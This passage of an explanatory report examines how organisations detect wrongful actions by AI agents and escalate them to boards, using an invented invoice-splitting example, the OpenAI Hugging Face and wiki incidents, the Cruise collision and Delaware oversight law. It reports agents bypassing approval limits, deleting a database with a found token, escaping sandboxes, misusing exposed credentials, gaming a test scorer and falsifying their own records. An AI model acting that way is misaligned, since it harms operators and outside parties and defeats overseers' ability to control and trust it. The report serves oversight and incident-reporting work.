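# Detecting wrongful actions by AI systems in organisations and reporting them to the board

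## What a wrongful action by an AI system is, and who needs to know of it

A wrongful action by an AI system is one that breaks the law or the rules of the organisation that runs the system, or goes beyond the limits of the system's task. Organisations have long used audits, hotlines, compliance departments and board committees to catch employees who do such things and report them to the people in charge. AI systems now do some of the work that employees did, such as paying bills, changing software and writing to customers, often with no person checking each step. The methods for finding and reporting their wrongful actions come from computer security, accounting and company law, which took shape before such systems existed.

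Systems that work this way are called AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines them as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Most consist of a language model, which produces text, and surrounding software that turns some of that text into requests to other programs, such as a browser, a database or a banking system. Each request is called a tool call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, treats this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

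In an invented example, a furniture maker's purchasing department uses an AI agent to check invoices against deliveries and pay them. Its written instructions let it pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 per invoice, and anything larger needs the purchasing manager's approval. A timber supplier sends an invoice for $18,400, and the agent pays it in two transfers of $9,200 without asking anyone. The timber has arrived, the price is right and the company has lost nothing. This is still a wrongful action, because the agent paid more on one invoice than its instructions allowed.

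### What counts as wrongful

The bank let both transfers through, so the agent stayed within its technical access while it broke its instructions. This also happens in real cases. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem in April 2026. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token permitted deletion, so a test that checked only access would have found nothing wrong.

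The definition does not require harm either, which sets it apart from most official ones. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, and calls an event that is only potentially harmful a "hazard". *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for counting harmless breaches. It argues that a person who delegates a task grants a certain scope, and that an agent which leaves that scope has failed whatever follows. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran them with four models, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. On matched pairs of tasks, the rate was similar whether the overstep caused direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%), so a register of harmful events alone would miss much of the same behaviour. The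 19.2% should not be read as an estimate for ordinary business use, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden action possible.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that overly broad definitions produce so many reports that they obscure the serious ones. That warning concerns formal reports to governments, where a higher threshold makes sense. Inside an organisation, staff can sort minor breaches from serious ones if they hear of both.

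An incident here means one or more wrongful actions that the organisation investigates as a single event. If the purchasing agent splits eleven more invoices during March, the company has twelve wrongful actions but can sensibly treat them as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two questions as unsolved: when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. An organisation has to pick a rule and keep to it, because the start date of every incident depends on that rule.

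Three neighbouring terms overlap with wrongful action.

A plain malfunction is a failure to do the work properly. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which an accounting agent repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted value and ran up about $50,000 in charges in under an hour. According to Churchill, nobody had given the agent a limit, so it broke no spending rule and the episode was a plain malfunction. If its instructions had capped spending at $500, the same loop would have been both a malfunction and a wrongful action.

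Misuse is wrongdoing by a person who uses the system as a tool. The Australian Government's summary of the *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) likewise lists malicious use and malfunction separately. If a clerk tells the purchasing agent to pay a sham supplier, the payment breaks the company's rules, but the clerk is the one to investigate. Misuse and wrongful action by the agent can occur together when an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an invoice, which is known as prompt injection. The agent has then gone beyond its task and the company has been attacked, so the company should record both. Looking for attackers is not enough, because in the runs by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

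Misalignment means behaviour or goals that a system's designers did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds this idea common to the various definitions and cites an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This behaviour was misaligned but broke no law or company rule. An agent can also act wrongfully without being misaligned, for example by charging customers an illegal fee because its designers told it to.

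### Why machine intent can wait

The purchasing agent may have split the invoice because a payment form capped each transfer, or the model may have produced text about the approval rule and a way round it. In both cases $18,400 left the company without approval, and the purchasing manager can establish that from the instructions and the bank statement. In their scheme for analysing incidents, Ezell and colleagues likewise class "cognitive errors" by observable flaws in output or behaviour and assume no human-like mental state.

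American regulators seem to be heading the same way, at least on consumer protection. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, though criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Brinsa, who reports the remark, adds that no rule, statute or court ruling supports it yet.

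Overseers will want to know whether an agent concealed its steps or misread a form, because the two call for different remedies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue of 44 cases, scores each for overreach and for deception, and finds elements of both in 25. It scores deception by the steps the agent took to avoid detection, so this too is a matter of conduct. Investigators can look for such steps once they have a report, so a clerk who has seen two odd payments does not need to work out whether the agent hid anything before telling someone.

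### The traces an agent leaves

A full activity log, as Ezell and colleagues describe it, contains the developer's and user's instructions, any outside text the model read, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and answers, and a time and identifier for each. For the timber invoice, it would show the $10,000 limit followed by two payment calls. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text the model produces before it acts. It sometimes contains an explicit plan to cheat, but it does not always match the process that led to the action. Tool calls are stronger evidence, and the bank's statement is stronger still because the agent cannot edit it.

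None of the agents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the catalogue can include only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed, and its compilers say they cannot rule out much worse ones.

Logs may also be deleted, or never kept. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some approved customers. Logs can also identify the wrong party, as when the purchasing agent logs in with the manager's password and the bank's records show the manager as the user. This is one reason *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes traceable identity, alongside auditability,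 in its ten principles for managing agents.

### The people involved

The building team is the people who develop, train or configure the AI system, whether they work inside the organisation or at a supplier. They understand the logs best, and any finding against the system is partly about their own work.

Security staff protect the organisation's computers and accounts, mostly from intruders. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that security reporting assumes an attacker whose victim is the system's operator, whereas safety reporting is meant to protect outsiders from the AI system. An agent that overpays with valid credentials does not fit the security pattern well, and a security analyst may see only normal business. Compliance officers and lawyers judge whether an act broke a rule or a law, and whether the organisation must tell anyone outside. Internal auditors check the controls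 managers set up, and report to the board instead of to those managers.

Overseers are the people who answer for the system but did not build it: senior officers such as the chief executive and the finance director, the board of directors, and its committees. A board committee is a small group of directors who handle one subject, such as audit or risk, for the whole board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's investigation into how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

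A board typically meets a few times a year and works from papers that managers prepare. Between meetings, a single director can read, telephone an officer, ask for documents or press for a special meeting, but usually cannot order the agent's shutdown alone, because directors decide as a body. A committee can convene faster and make any decision the board has delegated to it. The board's standing orders also stay in force between meetings, such as a rule that the finance director must call the audit committee's chair within a week of learning of any unapproved payment. Directors do not watch the payment system, so between meetings they rely on others to tell them what has happened. They are still legally expected to set up a system that informs them and to act on what it shows.

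### From onset to outside notice

At the furniture maker the news travels as follows.

| Step | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 2 March | The agent pays the timber invoice in two transfers, the first wrongful action of the incident |
| Trace | 2 March | The agent's log and the bank record both transfers |
| First human sight | 11 March | An accounts clerk sees two payments against one invoice and makes a note |
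| Recognition | 24 March | A compliance officer reads the note, finds eleven more split invoices and classes them all as an incident |
| Escalation | 26 March | The compliance officer tells the finance director |
| Board notice | 2 April | The finance director tells the chair of the audit committee |
| Outside notice | 9 April | The company tells its external auditor |

The wrongful action could have been stopped at any stage. If the agent had asked the purchasing manager at the start, a human would have known about the matter before any money moved. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% when they did not, though this is a correlation. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, finds that models ask less often in practice than their own judgements about the same situations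 suggest.

A wrongful action may leave a record without alerting anyone. For example, an alarm set at $10,000 does not go off for two payments of $9,200 each. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, records what each party to a disputed transaction saw, but someone still has to raise the dispute. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes the protocol as no help when an agent buys something that its owner did not approve.

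A person will usually see a wrongful action only if they have a reason to look. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents are a wider class than agents breaking rules, but the figure gives some idea of how much reporting can depend on people even where automated monitoring is in place.

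Recognition is the moment when a responsible person first classes the events as an incident. Here it came 13 days after the clerk's note. The clerk had assumed that the supplier took instalments. Trained responders make similar judgements. On 27 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in came to light, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

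Escalation means passing a report to someone with more authority, under a rule or by judgement. At the furniture maker, it might have failed innocently if the compliance officer had asked the building team about the split payments, heard that a fix was on its way, and closed the file. News can also stay inside one team. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that an internal team had seen activity on a message board in late May, but that the message board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July.

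The finance director, in turn, might have thought $18,400 too small to report to the board, or might have waited until the next quarterly meeting and reported it as a payment problem that had been fixed. In the second case, the directors would not have learned that an agent had bypassed an approval rule twelve times.

Whether an organisation must report a wrongful action to anyone outside it depends on the law and the harm. Sidhu and colleagues set out the legal deadlines. The EU AI Act allows 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law covers the furniture maker's split timber invoices, but the company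 tells its auditor about them because they cast doubt on its financial controls. A lawyer who considered only the statutes could have decided that nobody outside needed to know, and so could a manager who thought that fixing the problem counted as reporting it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident response, which means containing and repairing the problem, from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority, and warns against confusing them.

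### Organisations that build and organisations that buy

An organisation that builds its own system can hold the complete logs, the model and the history of changes to it. But the team that builds the system often answers to the same senior officers who would receive a complaint about it, and people close to the evidence have a reason to play it down.

The furniture maker more likely bought its agent. The company sees the payments, but may not see the model's reasoning or know that the supplier changed the model the day before the first split invoice. There may also be several suppliers. At PocketOS, the model came from Anthropic, the coding tool from Cursor and the storage from a cloud provider. Brinsa distinguishes three layers: developers, who set the system's default behaviour; deployers, who grant credentials and spending limits; and users, who make the immediate request. An investigator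 may need records from all of them.

When a company buys an agent, some of the people who set it up are still its own employees. The employee who typed the $10,000 limit into the agent's instructions and connected the bank account has as much reason as the supplier's engineers to hope that the fault lies elsewhere. A purchase contract can secure some of what the buyer lacks by requiring the supplier to store logs for longer, give notice of model changes and report similar incidents at other customers. Without a clause on incidents, a supplier that has already seen its agent split invoices at forty other firms may say nothing, and the furniture maker won't find out until its clerk gets to the bank statement.

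## Cases in which people inside knew before those in charge did

The clerk's unread note at the furniture maker is an invented example, but public records of three real cases give enough detail to trace how the news passed from person to person. Two took place at OpenAI in 2026. The third was a collision in San Francisco in October 2023 involving a driverless taxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors.

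### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep the agents apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. In the spring of 2026, agents in these sandboxes could still reach a shared server called Artifactory, which supplied software packages. Some began leaving files there for other agents to read, and used them to share ways of getting onto the internet. In July, several hundred of these agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how to fool the automatic scorer of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software.

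Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report on the incident. Willison (2026) reports the date of 11 June in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The last row comes from a statement to Fortune.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message, asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody |
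| 13 May | Another agent searches Hugging Face with a stranger's exposed credential | Nobody |
| About 26 May | Agents use the package server to reach the internet | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 11 June | OpenAI starts training the model that will drive the July attack | Not applicable |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool picks up agents scanning the internal network | On-call responders |
| 5 July | Responders open a security incident after agent activity brings the server down | Leaders of incident response, who see a compromised server |
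| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which announces a breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert goes off as agents attack OpenAI's own research network | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the breach | The public |
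| 24 July | OpenAI states that a board committee is overseeing its review | The committee, at the latest |

Even the start date is open to argument. Four days before the first message, an agent with an impossible task tried to get round the block on internet access through the same server. The attempt failed, but it already went beyond the limits of the task, so 8 May is a better candidate for the start date than 12 May. A more serious episode followed on 13 May, when an agent that was allowed to use the internet searched Hugging Face with someone else's credential, which had been exposed online. This was the first time an agent used a stranger's credential on the site, which other agents later attacked. OpenAI describes the episode in the body of its technical report but leaves it out of the list of key events at the end, which goes straight from 12 May to 26 May, so anyone who dated the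 incident from that list would miss it.

#### Late May and June

The internal team that saw an agent using the message board around 26 May also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has not published which team this was, how many people were on it or whom they told, so it is impossible to tell whether the building team kept the news to itself or whether people outside that team saw the activity and did not know where to report it.

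The silence may have been innocent. Researchers who train models see them cheat all the time, and may have seen one agent reading another's note as one more curiosity to write up later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites an earlier finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. This explains the silence about the message board better than the silence about the internet access, which meant that a barrier had failed. OpenAI's judgement varies slightly between two documents published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have".

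The delay mattered because on 11 June OpenAI began training an experimental model, meant to be highly persistent, that could reach the package server and read what earlier agents had left there. OpenAI later found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the model. If the people who planned the training had known about the message board, they could have cleared it or cut off the server first. They might have gone ahead anyway, but it seems nobody gave them the choice.

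On 27 June, on-call responders found the message board and let the ExploitGym run continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response still did not know about it eight days later. This was the second time that information had not reached the people who needed it. In late May, it did not get from an internal team to the people who handle incidents, which could happen in any company where research and security are separate departments. After 27 June, it apparently did not get from the responders on duty to the leaders of their own function.

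#### The wrong incident

On 5 July the leaders recognised that a server had been compromised. Responders had found an unauthorised administrator account and changes to the server's configuration. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

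This was a competent response to an intrusion. An outside supplier was told about the software flaw within a day, but OpenAI's incident leaders still did not understand that agents meant to work alone had been cooperating for weeks. Rebuilding the server incidentally wiped the agents' message board, and they had a new one by the evening of 8 July.

This second board had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

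#### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned its internal network, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. In the hours after the alert, the agents took control of part of a research cluster. Responders then shut down the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, so on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. Hugging Face therefore supplied much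 of the evidence linking the two events, without access to OpenAI's logs.

#### What executives and the board heard

Some warnings did reach senior officers, though they were about weak monitoring rather than an incident. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times investigation of 29 September, which reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident. They were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to get the models out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. Since the warning had reached the executives, a better channel to them would have changed nothing, although a channel to the board might have.

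Once OpenAI understood the scale of the July events, the teams responding to them reported regularly to executive leadership. It is less clear when the board learned of them. The technical report describes the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as providing independent oversight at board level, but does not give the date on which the committee was told about the agents. The earliest firm date for the committee's involvement is 24 July, when a spokesperson told Fortune that it was overseeing the review. The web page of OpenAI's first disclosure, dated 21 July, contains nearly the same sentence (OpenAI, 2026), but the company added to the page later and may have added that sentence then.

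The committee therefore knew by 24 July and may well have known some days earlier. Nothing OpenAI has published shows whether any director heard at the time about the late-May sighting, the decision of 27 June or the incident of 5 July.

#### How far the account can be trusted

Almost everything known about who knew what inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI or from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated from outside, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, had over a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents' work, and took no payment. But they studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the events in training from May onwards, so their work does not provide the missing independent evidence on this question. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents'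 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary under the same title, adds that OpenAI had defined the period they were to examine.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text. The investigators state that, except where they marked a removal, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is good evidence about the agents, but it doesn't help explain why an internal team's observation in May went no further.

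In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter in response to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Some of the people best placed to explain the sequence of events therefore no longer work at OpenAI, though the dispute does not show that the company punished anyone for what they had found.

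### The wiki incident

While agents were filling the message board on OpenAI's own server, others that had been given ordinary web-search tasks were doing much the same on public websites. The main site was DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), agents posted there roughly 17,000 times under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". They shared answers, discussed how to predict the questions, and exchanged methods for getting out of their sandboxes.

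The first successful post on DSEwiki dates from 24 May. Willison lists test edits on another wiki from 11 May, which would put the start a day before the first message on OpenAI's own server. In June a moderator of the German wiki noticed the traffic and started deleting the posts, and the agents put up backup pages. On 21 June someone using addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network browsed the site the way a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day.

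The public learned of all this on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction from the wiki's edit history. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that outsiders had found the posts by searching the open web.

#### Who at OpenAI knew

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, infers from the visits and other evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face breach. The inference is strong if "OpenAI" means at least one person who worked there. A human visitor from the company's network would probably have noticed thousands of machine-written posts, and the editing stopped a day later. But an internet address doesn't show the visitor's role at the company. The visitor may have been a researcher who ended the run and told nobody, or the run may have finished on its own.

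Reuters had inside sources for its first article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the matter as well as the new research. A day later, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) repeated Reuters' earlier finding that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face.

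"Weeks" is vague, but it fits a date in July or August more naturally than 21 June. If the company's leadership first heard of the wiki in July or August, somebody at the company had looked at it well before then, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened in between. It is also possible that some leaders knew in June and Reuters' sources were unaware of this. The public evidence is not enough to show which is right.

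Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, writes that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports a spokesperson's statement that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. As reported, both denials are about lawyers, so neither addresses the allegation about executives.

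#### OpenAI's reason

OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as research. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE. It reported such findings in publications such as system cards, which describe a model's testing. OpenAI saw the wiki episode as another instance of behaviour it had already documented. The Hugging Face incident was a security breach at two companies, so it went through the usual incident response, and OpenAI disclosed it the day after making the connection. The company has since promised a framework for disclosing misalignment.

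This reason deserves some weight, because the agents filled up a nearly abandoned website and nobody has reported stolen data or lost money there. A laboratory that treated every case of cheating in training as an incident would soon have more incidents than its staff could handle. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but accepts that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit either category.

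This explains less well why the news did not spread inside the company. The agents had written on somebody else's website thousands of times without permission, and a moderator was spending time clearing up after them. They were also trading ways to escape their sandboxes, which is a security matter. Somebody at OpenAI had apparently seen this by 21 June. Six days later, the on-call responders found agents using the package server as a message board and had to decide whether that was serious. It would have helped them to know that other agents had just done the same on the open internet, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they knew.

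OpenAI's and Reuters' accounts are compatible. According to OpenAI, the people who saw the wiki did not report it because they did not class it as an incident. According to Reuters, the leadership later learned of it but did not tell anyone outside the company.

Several outsiders had given OpenAI a chance to mention the wiki. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan the company refused to answer. METR and Redwood's investigation covered the period from 26 June onwards, starting four days after editing on the wiki stopped. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August described agents leaving notes "in some external system" and gave a made-up example, but it named no website. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not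 say when.

The public record does not show whether any director or board committee knew about the wiki before 4 September. The Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the Hugging Face review by late July, but it is not known whether the committee learned of the wiki through that review.

### Reporting duties and investigations after the OpenAI incidents

OpenAI may have had no duty under American state law to report the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. This category applies only if the behaviour occurs outside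 a test designed to provoke it and the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet.

They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Wijk and colleagues have since found that agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications. This makes it easier to argue that the deception condition was met, though the agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the automatic scorer, not the staff. It remains uncertain whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met. In July, a lawyer could have honestly told an employee that the company probably did not have to report.

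Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the breach, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it by early September, according to The Next Web. If state investigators obtain internal messages and committee papers, they could establish whom the internal team told in May and when the board first heard, both of which OpenAI's own reports leave out.

### The Cruise collision

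On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The car was not an agent built on a language model, and its behaviour was closer to a malfunction than to breaking an instruction, but the case is relevant here because of how the news was handled.

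Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had responded to the accident, and in January 2024 published the firm's report to the boards of Cruise and General Motors. On the night of the accident, employees began studying video from the car. An early clip showed the impact but not the dragging, while a longer one showed both. By the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging.

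Senior officers therefore learned of the dragging within a day, but Cruise did not make it clear to people outside the company. Its statements to the press described the human driver's part in the accident and left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct them after its leaders learned of it. In meetings with regulators, staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections disrupted the playback in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the car's second movement from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

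Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise's staff meant to deceive the regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators. Leaders had also been preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had caused the accident. The finding is plausible, although a firm may be lenient when reviewing a company that hired it. So many people knew about the dragging that each could assume a colleague had mentioned it, and those who had shown a regulator the video could believe that they had reported it. In the OpenAI cases, by contrast, too few of the right people knew.

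The review's main findings concern employees, regulators and the press. They do not establish when the non-executive directors of Cruise or General Motors first learned that the car had dragged the woman. The boards received a full account from outside management, but only more than three months after the collision and after Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, had resigned.

The legal consequences came more from the omission than from the driving. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the US road safety regulator for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

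## What the law requires of a board

Cruise paid its own fines, but company law determines whether directors can be held personally responsible for something nobody told them about. For many large American companies, that means Delaware law. Roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank.

Delaware directors owe their oversight duty to the company. A stockholder who thinks they have breached it can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, so any damages go to the company. Directors usually respond with a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue. The best-known rulings against directors denied such motions, so they did not find that anyone had breached the duty.

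Directors owe this duty to the company, so harm to outsiders matters only if the company suffers as well. The people who ran the German wiki could not have sued OpenAI's directors for poor oversight. A stockholder would have had trouble too, because nobody has reported that the wiki episode itself cost OpenAI any money.

### From Caremark to McDonald's

Caremark International was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and 90 branches. Federal law forbade it to pay doctors for referring patients covered by Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. Caremark had consulting and research contracts with doctors, some of whom referred such patients to it. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Stockholders sued the directors, the two sides settled, and a judge had to decide whether the settlement was fair.

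The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) is famous for Chancellor William Allen's reasoning that a board must try in good faith to have a system that brings it information, even when nothing looks wrong. A 1963 decision, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, had suggested that directors could wait until they had grounds for suspicion. Allen wrote that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make directors liable, and he found a "very low probability" that Caremark's directors had breached any duty. The company had an internal audit plan, written rules on contracts with doctors and an ethics hotline, and its outside auditor had reported no material weaknesses in its controls.

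Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid about $50 million in fines and penalties to resolve investigations under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions. The Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal of a stockholder suit against fifteen current and former directors (Richards, Layton & Finger, *The AmSouth Litigation*, 2020). The bank had a reporting system, and the plaintiffs could not point to red flags that had reached the board.

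The court said that directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, which includes ignoring the red flags it produced. In either case, according to the passage reproduced by Compliance Week, a plaintiff must show that the directors "knew that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations".

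*Stone* also classed an oversight failure as a breach of loyalty rather than a breach of care. Delaware companies routinely adopt a charter clause that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness, but such a clause does not cover disloyalty. It therefore does not protect a director who knowingly neglects oversight.

For years plaintiffs almost always lost. That began to change with the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Listeria in its products killed three people in 2015. The company recalled everything it had sold, closed all its plants for a time and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Its managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but according to the complaint, as summarised in VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, none reached the board or appeared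 in its minutes. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it.

The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. *Marchand* adds that a board must itself arrange to hear about a risk that is "mission critical", meaning central to the company's business. Managers at Blue Bell were free to tell the directors about the listeria, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for a reporting system. No director had received a warning and ignored it, so the claim depended entirely on the lack of such a system.

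Boeing's directors faced claims on both grounds. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the claims against the directors proceed. As The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains, the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first and the second. The first crash was itself a warning, even though it did not come from Boeing's own reporting system.

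The case settled for a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing and changes to its governance. Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. It now aims to report a significant safety incident to the board or the committee within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

None of these decisions settled whether officers, who run the company day to day, had the same duty. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) held that they do. David Fairhurst was head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. In both 2016 and 2018, employees filed coordinated harassment complaints with a federal agency and walked out in protest. According to the plaintiffs, his department ignored complaints, employees feared retaliation, and he harassed staff himself. More than thirty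 people saw one incident at a party for the human resources staff.

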